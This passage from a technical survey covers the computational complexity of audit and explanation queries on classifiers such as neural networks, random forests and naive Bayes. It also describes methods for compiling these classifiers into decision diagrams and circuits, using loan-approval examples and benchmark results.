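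For counting, too, there are alternatives outside the original map, such as extended affine decision trees, which date from 2013. These trees can branch on whether an odd or even number of features in a chosen set are true, and they support counting in polynomial time. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) presents a function that has a small tree of this kind but no d-DNNF of polynomial size. If a classifier depends on such odd-or-even patterns, an auditor may be able to count its approvals exactly even though every d-DNNF for it is too large to build.

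## How hard audit questions are on a model as trained

Developers usually choose a classifier for its accuracy, so an auditor is more likely to receive a neural network, a random forest or a scoring formula than a d-DNNF. Compiling such a model can take a lot of computation, and would be unnecessary if a computer could answer the audit questions efficiently on the original. A computer can do this for most questions about decision trees, but many basic questions about most other common classifiers are NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would also solve SAT in polynomial time.

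### Turning a SAT problem into a neural network

A threshold neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and a constant (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* shows how to turn any CNF into a network of such neurons. The construction removes clauses that contain both a feature and its negation, since these are always true, and creates a neuron for each remaining clause. A feature has weight 1 if it occurs in the clause, −1 if its negation does, and 0 if neither does. The bias is the number of negated features minus one. The neuron's total is the number of true literals in the clause minus one, so the neuron outputs 1 whenever at least one literal is true. A final neuron adds the outputs of the $k$ clause neurons and subtracts $k$, so it outputs 1 only if every clause is true.

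The loan classifier's CNF was (D or I) and (not-D or E) and (not-D or G). Its three clause neurons compute the totals D + I − 1, E − D and G − D. For an applicant who has a sufficient income, a past default and a job but is not in the group, these totals are 1, 0 and −1. The first two neurons output 1 and the third outputs 0, so the final total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the network declines the application.

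The translation takes polynomial time, so a fast way to find out whether such a network ever returns "yes" would also solve SAT quickly. The question is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. The network has exactly as many satisfying inputs as the CNF, so counting them is #P-complete. Both results hold even for networks with one hidden layer and weights of only −1, 0 and 1. Many networks instead use ReLU neurons, which output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that these neurons can imitate AND, OR and NOT gates, so the same results hold for ReLU networks.

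### Questions about a single decision

Barceló and colleagues asked whether the common belief that some classifiers are more interpretable than others has a counterpart in complexity theory. They compared FBDDs, which include decision trees, with perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons. A perceptron is a single neuron that applies a cut-off to a linear score. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network with hidden layers, here of ReLU neurons.

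| Question about one application | FBDD | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ entries change the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these entries guarantee the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some $k$ or fewer of the entries guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With these entries fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

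The class $\Sigma_2^p$, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever the remaining values are?" A *sufficient reason* is a set of entries that guarantees the decision.

In a decision diagram, an algorithm can find the smallest change by working from the leaves to the root. At each node, it records the fewest entries the applicant would have to change to reach the opposite decision from there. Following the applicant's own value adds no changes, and taking the other branch adds one. The declined applicant discussed earlier has a default, an income and a job, but is outside the group. At the node for G, one change leads to a loan. The number at the node for E is also one, since the applicant already has a job. It is one at the root too, because the applicant can either stay on the default branch and change G, or switch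 to the other branch, where the income already secures the loan.

For a perceptron, ranking the entries by how much each supports the decision is enough to find both the smallest change that would reverse it and the smallest sufficient reason for it. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for enough income and 2 for a job, subtracts 4 for a past default, and approves applications with at least 2 points. An applicant with enough income, a job and no default has 5 points. The clean record supports approval most, because a default would lower the score by 4, which is enough to cause a refusal. The clean record doesn't guarantee approval by itself, since an applicant with too little income and no job would have 0 points. Together with the income it does, because the score is then at least 3. The other entries support approval less than the clean record, so neither of them is enough alone, and the smallest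 sufficient reason has two entries.

Decision trees have no such ranking, because an entry's usefulness depends on which other entries are in the set. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees, although checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is easy. For multilayer perceptrons, even that check is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest reason also requires a search.

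Counting, by contrast, is easy for decision trees but #P-complete for perceptrons. The difficulty comes from large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the points example, a computer can go through the features one by one and tally how many combinations lead to each possible total. This takes time polynomial in the values of the weights, which can be exponential in their number of digits. Barceló and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons to within any chosen percentage. No such algorithm exists for multilayer perceptrons under standard assumptions.

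These results support the belief that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't show which of the two is easier. The usual complexity classes also don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues found a difference using *parameterised* complexity, which treats one part of the input, here the number of changes $k$, as small. By this measure, finding a small change that alters the decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. The result requires weights with few digits and assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

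### Seven kinds of classifier

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* extends the comparison to more classifiers and more questions. Its three explanation queries are to find a sufficient reason from which no entry can be dropped, to find the nearest input with the opposite decision, and to change as many of an applicant's "true" entries to "false" as possible without altering the decision. The six verification queries are closer to what a regulator might ask. Two are to count and to list the inputs in a class. Three others test whether everyone in a class has a certain feature, whether a feature is irrelevant, and whether the classifier is monotonic, for example whether a higher income can ever lead to someone being refused a loan. The last is to find how far the members of a class can be from a supposedly typical one.

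Decision trees support all nine, while DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, Boolean multilayer perceptrons and binarized neural networks support none, unless P equals NP. The NP-completeness result for decision trees concerns the smallest sufficient reason, but for sufficient reasons the nine require only one from which nothing can be dropped. If a lender accepts anyone with a guarantor, or with both a job and savings, then an applicant with all three has two such reasons: the guarantor alone, and the job with the savings. One can find such a reason by starting with all the entries and dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the decision, but the result may not be the smallest.

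The dropping method fails if a reason only has to make the decision likely, because fixing one more entry can lower the decision's probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding such a reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, and even if the reason doesn't have to be the smallest.

It may seem surprising that decision lists are as hard as neural networks. A decision list is a series of rules of which the first that applies determines the outcome. The loan classifier can be written as four rules:

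1. No past default and insufficient income: decline.
2. Past default and no job: decline.
3. Past default and outside the group: decline.
4. Everyone else: approve.

Each of the first three rules describes the applicants who violate one clause of the CNF, and any other CNF can be rewritten as a list of rules in the same way. Anyone can apply the list to a single applicant. But if the list had hundreds of rules, finding out whether any applicant reaches the last one would mean solving a SAT problem.

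The DNF result holds even though DNFs support consistency and clausal entailment, because the nine queries must work for refusals as well as approvals. The refusals of a DNF classifier form a CNF, so checking whether it ever refuses anyone means solving SAT.

### A hardness proof for random forests

A CNF with $k$ clauses can be turned into a random forest made up of one small decision tree for each clause and $k-1$ trees that always return "no". The tree for (not-D or E) tests D and returns "yes" if D is false. Otherwise, it tests E and returns "yes" if E is true. The forest has $2k-1$ trees, so a majority requires $k$ of them. Only the $k$ clause trees can return "yes", so the forest returns "yes" exactly when all the clauses are true. The loan classifier becomes a forest of five trees, two of which always return "no".

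An auditor might want to test whether membership of the group, G, ever affects a forest's decisions. We can take any CNF that does not mention G, add G as a clause, and turn the result into a forest. If some input satisfies the original CNF, the forest approves an applicant with those features inside the group and declines the same applicant outside it. If no input satisfies the original CNF, the forest declines everyone and G makes no difference. A polynomial-time test for whether G matters would therefore solve SAT.

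Adding not-G instead of G gives the proof for monotonicity. Changing G from false to true can then turn an approval into a refusal if and only if the CNF has a satisfying input.

The proofs for the other classifiers differ only in the translation. Boosted trees are forests with weighted votes, so it suffices to give every tree the same weight. Binarized neural networks are slightly harder, because their weights can only be 1 or −1 and the neuron for a clause must ignore features outside that clause. The translation therefore feeds every feature into the network twice, and a neuron ignores a feature by giving its two copies opposite weights, which cancel.

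### Classifiers that compare applicants with past cases

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores examples with known decisions and gives each new input the decision of the closest one. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Čepek and Glišić, 2024) determines which operations such a classifier supports when all features are Boolean, distance is the number of features on which two inputs differ, and no input is equally close to "yes" and "no" examples.

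Consistency is trivial, because the classifier can return "yes" if and only if it stores a "yes" example. For the implicant query, suppose the classifier stores 111 as a "yes" and 000 as a "no", so that it follows the majority of three features. To test whether the first two features guarantee a "yes" when both are true, one changes them to true in the "no" example, which gives 110. This is one change from 111 and two from 000, so it is closer to the "yes" example and the guarantee holds. If only the first feature is fixed to true, the result is 100, which is closer to 000, so the guarantee fails. With more examples, one repeats the test for every "no" example. Swapping the "yes" and "no" examples negates the classifier, so clausal entailment and enumeration are also easy.

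Equivalence and sentential entailment, however, are coNP-complete, and counting is NP-hard. The classifier also does not support conditioning, or fixing the values of some features, which all the languages in the original map support. Čepek and Glišić show this with the rule "at least half of these $4k$ features are true", for which $2k+2$ examples are enough. Once $k$ of the features are known to be true, the rule becomes "at least $k$ of these $3k$ features are true", which needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $k$. An auditor could therefore check what guarantees a loan for people in a subgroup, but might be unable to write down a nearest-neighbour classifier for that subgroup alone. Čepek and Glišić conjecture that fixing a single feature is always possible in polynomial time.

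### One applicant or all applicants

Most of the explanation queries above concern one applicant, but an auditor may want to know which features matter for anyone at all. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that the general question is often easier than the question about one applicant. In the paper, a set of features is *globally sufficient* if knowing their values always determines the decision. In the table below, the first entry in each cell is for one applicant and the second is for all applicants.

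| Question | FBDD | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | $\Pi_2^p$-complete / coNP-complete |

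Here a feature is redundant for an applicant if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any part of it is dropped. $\Pi_2^p$ is the counterpart of $\Sigma_2^p$ for questions that begin with "for all".

The global question is easier for decision diagrams and multilayer networks because it has only one minimal answer. If two sets of features are each globally sufficient, so is their overlap. When two applicants agree on the overlap, a third can match the first applicant on one set and the second applicant on the other, so all three must get the same decision. A computer can therefore start with all the features, drop unnecessary ones in any order, and always end with the same set, which is also the smallest. For a neural network with $n$ features, this takes about $n$ calls to a program that verifies properties of networks. For a single applicant,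 there can be roughly $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ minimal sufficient reasons, and any of them may be the smallest.

It can be hard to determine whether a protected feature ever changes a perceptron's decision, even when every weight in its linear formula is visible. Suppose a lender scores applicants in whole points, requires 600 for a loan, and gives one point for group membership. Membership can change a decision only if some combination of the other features totals exactly 599 points. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is the NP-complete subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues also use in their proofs. A computer can list all reachable totals for an ordinary scorecard, but this becomes impractical when the weights have many digits.

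### Searching inside the network

Some researchers try to find the parts of a neural network that produce a certain behaviour, rather than asking about inputs and decisions. They call a connected group of neurons a "circuit", a term unrelated to the AND/OR circuits of knowledge compilation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined many versions of this search on multilayer perceptrons. In a basic version, the task is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input.

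Many of these problems are NP-hard, and some are hard for $\Sigma_2^p$. Restricting the search to shallow networks does not generally help, and many versions are hard even to approximate. Adolfi and colleagues did find easier substitutes, including a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, but may also contain unnecessary ones. Such a circuit can be useful for experiments on the network, but it is weaker evidence for an auditor, because a circuit that matches the network on the inputs tested may behave differently on others.

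### Approximate explanations and further disclosures

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, and a semifactual describes one that would have made no difference. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review what is known about computing both. They find that generating either is hard in many cases and prove that, under certain assumptions, even approximating them is hard. A law that entitles every declined applicant to be told the smallest change that would have secured a loan may therefore require something that lenders cannot always compute. Lenders may not always be able to compute a change that is nearly as small, either.

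Another complication is that applications often arrive piece by piece. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, gives the example of a lender who approves an applicant with a stable income and low debt, rejects them after learning of a recent default, and approves them again when a guarantor appears. Li asks for the smallest set of facts after which no further disclosure from a fixed list can change the decision. The classifier is given as an "atlas" of the combinations of facts that trigger an approval and those that cancel one.

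| Question | Application declined | Application approved |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts safe against further disclosures? | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a safe set of at most $k$ facts? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

These results measure difficulty relative to the size of the atlas, a compiled form that may be exponentially larger than the original classifier, so their baseline differs from that of the results on trained networks. An auditor can read a decision off the atlas quickly but may be unable to find the smallest safe set, even after translating the classifier into this particular form.

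### Does the worst case matter?

All these hardness results concern the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) calls it a misconception that problems intractable in theory are also intractable in practice. The standard counterexample is the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which can take exponential time but rarely does. SAT solvers, which answer one question at a time, are another example.

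The proofs give some reason to agree. In the random forest above, almost half of the trees ignore the applicant and the rest encode a formula. Training on ordinary loan data is unlikely to produce such a forest. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis is a limitation and suggest looking for the parameters that determine how hard a classifier is to interpret in practice. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* leaves practical difficulty to future experiments and proposes studying more restricted classifiers, such as decision lists with a limit on the length of each rule.

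Short rules and shallow trees don't guarantee an easy audit, though. SAT is NP-complete even when every clause has three literals. The translations above turn such formulas into decision lists with at most three conditions per rule, and into random forests whose trees test at most three features each. A classifier can be easy to learn and still hard to audit, since decision lists with short rules are efficiently learnable in a standard theoretical sense.

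Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to say which special assumptions would be justified. They also cite experiments in which circuit-finding methods disagreed with each other or returned circuits that did not match the network's behaviour. These results are weak evidence of computational hardness, because a method can also fail for other reasons, such as a poor choice of what to search for.

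Experiments that measure the difficulty directly are encouraging but small. Li trained decision trees on data about credit, income and breast cancer, using between 6 and 12 Boolean features. With 12 features, the median size of the smallest safe set was between two and four facts, and the largest had five. The running time of Li's exact method depends mainly on the number of maximal sets of disclosures that lead to a refusal, which never exceeded ten. But 12 features give only 4,096 possible inputs, few enough to check one by one, so these experiments cannot show how the difficulty grows. On artificial classifiers that Li built to be hard, the smallest safe set contained half of all the facts. Shi and colleagues got exact answers for two digit-recognition networks with 256 input features, but the networks were small and the task was easy.

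A hardness result is a poor reason for an auditor not to try to analyse a particular model, but it makes promising an answer by a fixed date risky. The risk is greater if the company that supplies the model would benefit from a failed audit and can choose a model that is hard to analyse.

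## Compiling a trained classifier into a circuit

An auditor can compile any classifier by running it on every possible input and recording the decisions, but with thirty binary features that means about a billion runs. Practical compilers instead use how a particular kind of classifier reaches its decisions. A naive Bayes classifier adds up evidence and compares the total with a cut-off. A neural network does this many times, and a random forest counts votes.

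### Classifiers that add up a score

A naive Bayes classifier computes a probability, but its decision depends only on a sum. Chan and Darwiche (2012; first published in 2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, express each probability $p$ as log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The log-odds of a class $c$, given the feature values $e_1,\dots,e_n$, are then

$$\log O(c\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)=\log O(c)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{e_i},\qquad w_{e_i}=\log\frac{\Pr(e_i\mid c)}{\Pr(e_i\mid \text{not } c)}.$$

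In the pregnancy example, the probability before any test is 87%, or 1.90 in log-odds. The urine test is positive for 73% of pregnant patients and 10.7% of the others, so a positive result adds 1.92 to the log-odds and a negative one subtracts 1.20. The classifier returns "yes" if the total reaches 2.20, the log-odds of 90%. Logistic regression and single threshold neurons also compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so one compiler works for all three.

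The compiler branches on the features in a fixed order and keeps a running total. Suppose a lender's neuron gives 2 points for a sufficient income (I), 1 for a job (E) and 1 for savings (S), subtracts 2 for a past default (D), and approves applications with at least 2 points. There are eight ways to fill in I, E and S, but they lead to only five totals:

| Points before D | Combinations of I, E and S | What remains to be tested |
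|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nothing: decline |
| 1 | 2 | nothing: decline |
| 2 | 2 | approve unless there is a default |
| 3 | 2 | approve unless there is a default |
| 4 | 1 | nothing: approve |

An applicant with only an income and one with only a job and savings both have 2 points, so their paths can merge. Paths with 2 and 3 points can also merge, because in both cases the outcome depends only on the default. The diagram has six test nodes, whereas a tree that tests all four features on every path has fifteen.

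The compiler can check whether two totals leave the same test without trying all the remaining inputs, because it stores with each node the interval of totals for which that node is correct. The "yes" leaf is correct for totals of 2 or more, and the "no" leaf for totals below 2. The node for D is correct if the total is at least 2 without the deduction and below 2 with it, which means at least 2 and below 4. In general, the compiler finds a node's interval by shifting each child's interval by the points on the branch that leads to it and taking the overlap. When a new path arrives at the same depth with a total inside a stored interval, the compiler reuses the node.

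How much merging shrinks the diagram depends on the weights. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) shows that with whole-number weights $w_i$ and threshold $T$, the diagram has at most on the order of $nW$ nodes, where $W=|T|+\sum_i|w_i|$. For the lender's neuron, $W$ is 8. The bound is called pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the values of the weights but not in the number of digits needed to write them. Each extra decimal digit of precision in the weights makes the bound ten times larger.

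With arbitrary real weights, every combination may have a different total, but merging still helps. After $k$ of $n$ yes/no features, there are at most $2^k$ paths. The other $n-k$ features can add at most $2^{n-k}$ different amounts, and two paths can merge if the same amounts would lift their running totals to the cut-off. There are therefore at most $2^{n-k}+1$ different remaining tests. The first limit is small near the root and the second is small near the leaves, so the diagram has on the order of $2^{n/2}$ nodes at most. For 30 features, the exact bound is 98,317 nodes, compared with more than a billion inputs.

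Chan and Darwiche generated 100 random classifiers of that size, and with a good feature order the diagrams averaged about 50,000 nodes. Diagrams for classifiers learned from real data were often further below the bound. One such classifier labels mushrooms using 22 features, many with several values, and has about $10^{14}$ possible inputs and a bound of about $10^8$ nodes. Its diagram needed only 43,638 nodes because many of the learned probabilities were 0 or 1. The classifier with the most features, 36, needed 59,905 nodes. Building a diagram of that size took less than five seconds.

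No compiler is likely to be fast on all such classifiers. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) proves that compiling naive Bayes classifiers into ordered decision diagrams is NP-hard. This is consistent with the subset-sum example in the previous section. An OBDD makes it easy to check whether group membership ever changes a decision, so a fast compiler for scores with long weights would let us solve the subset-sum problem quickly.

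### Bayesian networks with hidden variables

Naive Bayes classifiers treat the features as independent within each class. A general Bayesian network can also contain hidden variables. For example, a disease may cause an inflammation that nobody observes directly but that affects two test results. A single running total is then not enough to summarize the results so far, because they also carry information about the inflammation, which changes what to expect from later tests.

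Zhang and Darwiche handle this by keeping one number for each state of the hidden variables. Let $u$ be the feature values fixed so far, $v$ the remaining ones, and $s$ a state of the hidden variables that connect the two groups. For a classifier that picks the more probable of two classes,

$$P(\text{yes},u,v)-P(\text{no},u,v)=\sum_s \Delta_s(u)\,P(v\mid s),\qquad \Delta_s(u)=P(\text{yes},u,s)-P(\text{no},u,s).$$

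The probabilities $P(v\mid s)$ are never negative, so if every $\Delta_s(u)$ is positive, the answer is "yes" whatever the remaining features are, and if none is positive, the answer is "no". The compiler checks for these two cases as it fixes groups of features and stops branching once the decision is certain.

The algorithm first builds a circuit for all inputs outside a given class. This circuit is decomposable because the fixed features and the remaining ones do not overlap. It is also deterministic because the branches of each OR gate start with different values for the same features. Negating the circuit gives one for the class itself, in which the inputs of every OR gate share no variables. This property, the counterpart of decomposability for OR gates, is useful for computing explanations.

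Zhang and Darwiche tested the compiler on 554 problems from five Bayesian networks. Each problem had 13 to 30 features and a four-hour time limit. The compiler finished 492 problems, while the best earlier compiler, from 2019, finished 166. The programming language is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the new compiler is written in Python, which is usually slower than the Java used for the earlier one. On one problem with 22 features, the time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30. The new circuit had 2,453 nodes and represented a class of 1,719,892 inputs. On another problem the speedup was smaller, from 26,614 seconds to 1,936.

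The new method also works for more than two classes, by comparing each class with all the others. But the benchmark problems all have two classes, because the earlier compiler cannot handle more. The example with three classes is a diagnosis network with only 18 possible inputs, so it gives little evidence of the method's speed on larger problems with more than two classes.

### Neural networks

Shi and colleagues compile networks with yes/no inputs and threshold neurons. They first turn every neuron into a circuit, using the method above, and then connect the circuits in the same way as the neurons. The combined circuit represents the whole network, but it usually lacks decomposability and determinism, so a final step has to restore them.

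The network built from the loan classifier's CNF shows the problem. Its three clause neurons compile into (D or I), (not-D or E) and (not-D or G), and its final neuron compiles into an AND of their outputs. Each of these circuits is easy to query, but connecting them gives back the original CNF, in which all three inputs of the AND gate contain the variable D.

To restore the missing properties, the compiler works from the inputs towards the output. At each gate, it combines the SDDs of the gate's inputs into an SDD for its output. Joining the first two clauses of the loan network gives

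(not-D and I) or (D and E),

and joining the result with the third clause gives

(not-D and I) or (D and E and G),

which is the familiar loan circuit. As with OBDDs, a single join is cheap, but sizes can multiply over a long series of joins, so the whole compilation may take exponential time.

Merging keeps a single neuron's diagram small because the running total is all we need to know about the features already fixed. In a network, the same features usually feed many neurons, each with its own total. Ten neurons with 20 possible totals each can have $20^{10}$ combinations of totals, about ten trillion, and two paths can merge only if the whole network's output then depends on the remaining features in the same way. Small weights don't solve this problem, because networks with weights of only −1, 0 and 1 can represent any CNF, so a polynomial-time compiler for them would solve SAT in polynomial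 time.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless obtained small circuits for networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels:

| Digits | Test accuracy | Nodes in the SDD | Connections in the SDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 and 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 and 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

These circuits represent the networks exactly. The networks' design made them easier to compile. A 3-by-3 filter moves across the image in steps of two pixels, a 2-by-2 filter moves across the result in the same way, and a final neuron makes the decision. Each first-layer neuron therefore has only nine inputs. The filters also never reach the right and bottom edges of the image, so the decision can depend on at most 169 of the 256 pixels (a 13-by-13 area). A network in which every neuron is connected to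 every pixel could be much harder to compile.

Binarized neural networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, allow a simpler first step. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) codes the inputs as 1 and −1 too, so a neuron adds 1 for each input that matches its weight and subtracts 1 for each one that doesn't. The neuron therefore tests whether at least $k$ of its $n$ inputs match their weights. Its real-valued constants affect only $k$ and the direction of the test, so they don't need to be rounded. A diagram that counts the matches needs at most $k(n-k+1)$ nodes, or about 154,000 for 784 inputs and $k=392$.

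Their program, also called BDD4BNN, then combines the diagrams of all the neurons, but only for a chosen region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given image in at most a few pixels. This allowed them to analyse networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. An earlier program, which learned the diagram by querying the network, was limited to about 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. BDD4BNN gives exact counts inside the region, and was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than a method that only estimates them. The counts don't cover images outside the region, so an auditor can use BDD4BNN to examine how stable a decision is, but not to prove that a rule holds for every input.

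### Random forests and intermediate variables

A single decision tree is easy to write as a formula. Each leaf corresponds to an AND of the answers on the path to it, and the formula is the OR of these ANDs for the "yes" leaves. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) connects the formulas of all the trees in a random forest to a majority gate.

The majority is the difficult part. In a forest of 25 trees, at least 13 vote "yes" precisely when every group of 13 trees contains at least one "yes" vote. A CNF that states this directly has to cover 5,200,300 groups. In *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020), each tree's vote instead gets a variable of its own. For a forest of $p$ trees that needs $\tau$ votes to approve, the encoding consists of

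$$V_k \Leftrightarrow (\text{an OR of the paths to "yes" in tree } k),\qquad Y \Leftrightarrow (V_1+\dots+V_p\ge\tau).$$

The $V_k$ are *intermediate variables*, which describe steps in the classifier's computation rather than properties of the applicant. Adding a few more variables for partial sums turns the encoding into a CNF of moderate size.

The variables added by the encoding above do not distort the count. The features determine every vote and the votes determine the decision, so each input belongs to exactly one satisfying assignment of all the variables. Setting $Y$ to true and counting the satisfying assignments therefore gives the number of approved inputs. If the encoding left an added variable free, each input would be counted twice, once with the variable true and once with it false.

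The two-way arrows are essential for a correct count. Suppose an encoding required a tree to vote "yes" whenever its $V_k$ is true, but allowed $V_k$ to be false when the tree votes "yes". An auditor could still use it to find out whether the forest can approve anyone. But in a forest of three trees that needs two votes, an applicant with three "yes" votes would be counted four times, once with all three variables true and three times with one of them false. An auditor who reuses an encoding designed for a SAT solver should check that its arrows go both ways before counting.

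Audemard and colleagues illustrate their encoding with three trees that classify fruit by whether it is sweet, green and round. Besides the three features, the encoding has nine variables for votes, one for each tree and class, and three for decisions. It still has exactly eight satisfying assignments, one for each combination of features. A fruit with none of the three properties gets two votes as a grapefruit and two as a banana, so the forest puts it in both classes. A fruit with all three gets one vote for each class, so the forest doesn't classify it.

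A general-purpose compiler can then translate the encoding into a circuit. *The Language of Search* (Huang and Darwiche, 2007) shows how to turn a SAT solver into a compiler by making it search exhaustively and recording the search. The solver picks a variable, tries both values, simplifies the clauses each time and repeats this on the clauses that remain. Each choice becomes a decision node, and the solver can reuse its result when the same remaining problem comes up again. If the remaining clauses fall into groups with no variables in common, the solver compiles each group separately and joins the results with an AND gate.

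In the CNF of the loan classifier, setting D to false leaves the clause I, and setting D to true leaves the separate clauses E and G. The record of this search is again the loan circuit. If the solver doesn't split the clauses into groups, the record is an FBDD when the solver can choose the next variable freely and an OBDD when the order is fixed. If the solver does split them, the record is a d-DNNF.

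Some audit questions require a circuit whose only variables are features. For instance, two versions of a forest have different vote variables, which the auditor has to remove before comparing the versions. Removing variables in this way is called forgetting, and it generally cannot be done on a d-DNNF in polynomial time. Circuits produced by a search are an exception if the features determine the forgotten variables, because the auditor can then replace each decision on a vote with an OR gate. The gate is still deterministic, because an input that satisfied both branches would give the same vote two different values.

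To examine refusals, the auditor should set $Y$ to false rather than negate the whole encoding, because the negation is also true whenever the variables don't match a tree's actual vote.

### Compiling forests without extra variables

Ji and Darwiche's *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) avoids intermediate variables with a *sorting network*, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any list of values in order. Each comparison takes two votes, $a$ and $b$, and returns ($a$ or $b$) first and ($a$ and $b$) second. The first output is true if at least one of the two votes is "yes", and the second if both are. For $n$ trees, the $j$-th output of the complete network is true if at least $j$ trees vote "yes". Replacing each vote with the formula of its tree gives a circuit over the features alone. The comparisons add on the order of $n\log^2 n$ gates.

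With more than two classes, a class can win without a majority, so Ji and Darwiche compare the classes in pairs. Class A gets at least as many votes as class B if the number of votes for A plus the number of votes not for B is at least $n$. One sorting network can test this, and joining the tests against all other classes with AND gives the circuit for class A.

On forests of 15 to 100 trees of depth four, for 19 datasets, this took at most 7.11 seconds. With 1,000 trees, the slowest case took 323.9 seconds and produced circuits with 3,837,629 nodes in total. But these are plain NNF circuits, which do not support even a fast consistency check.

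To get circuits that are easier to query, Ji and Darwiche run the same sorting network on decision graphs and combine two graphs at every comparison. They make sure that no path tests for a value that earlier tests have ruled out. For yes/no features, such a graph is essentially an FBDD. The method has no useful bound on its running time, and the results vary enormously:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Test accuracy | Plain circuit | Decision graph |
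|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 98.7% | 2,355 nodes, 0.1 s | 39 nodes, 1 s |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 96.6% | 3,080 nodes, 0.1 s | 1,783 nodes, 14 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 83.0% | 288 nodes, 0.1 s | 581,795 nodes, 455 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 96.8% | 9,407 nodes, 0.7 s | 220,347 nodes, 2,248 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 100% | 1,576 nodes, 0.1 s | 1,506,962 nodes, 3,280 s |

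The sizes and times are averages per class. The number of trees is a poor guide to either. The 100 trees for threeOf9 have 2,830 nodes, but together they compute a function simple enough to represent with 39. The 25 trees for wine-recog have only 403 nodes, but their decision graphs are thousands of times larger. High accuracy doesn't mean that a forest is hard to compile either, although the 100% for wine-recog comes from only 27 test wines.

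### The largest classifiers compiled so far

The largest compilations reported in these works are:

| Classifier | Size | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 36 features | 2003 |
| Bayesian network with hidden variables | at least 29 features | 2026 |
| Single neuron | 256 inputs, with rounded weights | 2020 |
| Neural network, all inputs | 256 inputs | 2020 |
| Neural network, chosen region of inputs | 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons | 2021 |
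| Random forest, as a decision graph | 100 trees, 21 features | 2026 |
| Random forest, as a plain NNF circuit | 1,000 trees | 2026 |

The figure for Bayesian networks follows from the benchmark's totals. The benchmark contained 88 problems with 29 or 30 features. Zhang and Darwiche's compiler left only 62 problems unfinished in the whole benchmark, so it must have solved at least 26 of those 88.

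Credit scorecards and small medical classifiers are within this range, but modern image classifiers and language models, which have millions or billions of weights, are far outside it.

### What is lost on the way

A compiled classifier returns decisions without indicating confidence. It gives the same output for an applicant whose estimated probability of repaying the loan is just above the cut-off and one who is almost certain to repay. Audemard and colleagues note that compilers often use such probabilities to build a circuit but leave them out of the result. For the pregnancy classifier, according to Chan and Darwiche, any starting probability from 68.4% up to 97.0% leads to the same eight decisions, and hence to the same diagram. An auditor therefore cannot use the diagram to check whether the probabilities are accurate. If a lender also uses the score to set interest rates, the auditor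 needs a separate circuit for every cut-off that matters.

Dividing continuous features into intervals does not change a random forest's decisions if the intervals are split at all of the forest's thresholds. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) collects these thresholds from every tree. If each of a feature's $m$ intervals becomes a yes/no feature, it takes $m(m-1)/2$ clauses to prevent a value from falling in two intervals at once, or about half a million clauses for a thousand intervals. Adding intermediate variables can make the encoding more compact.

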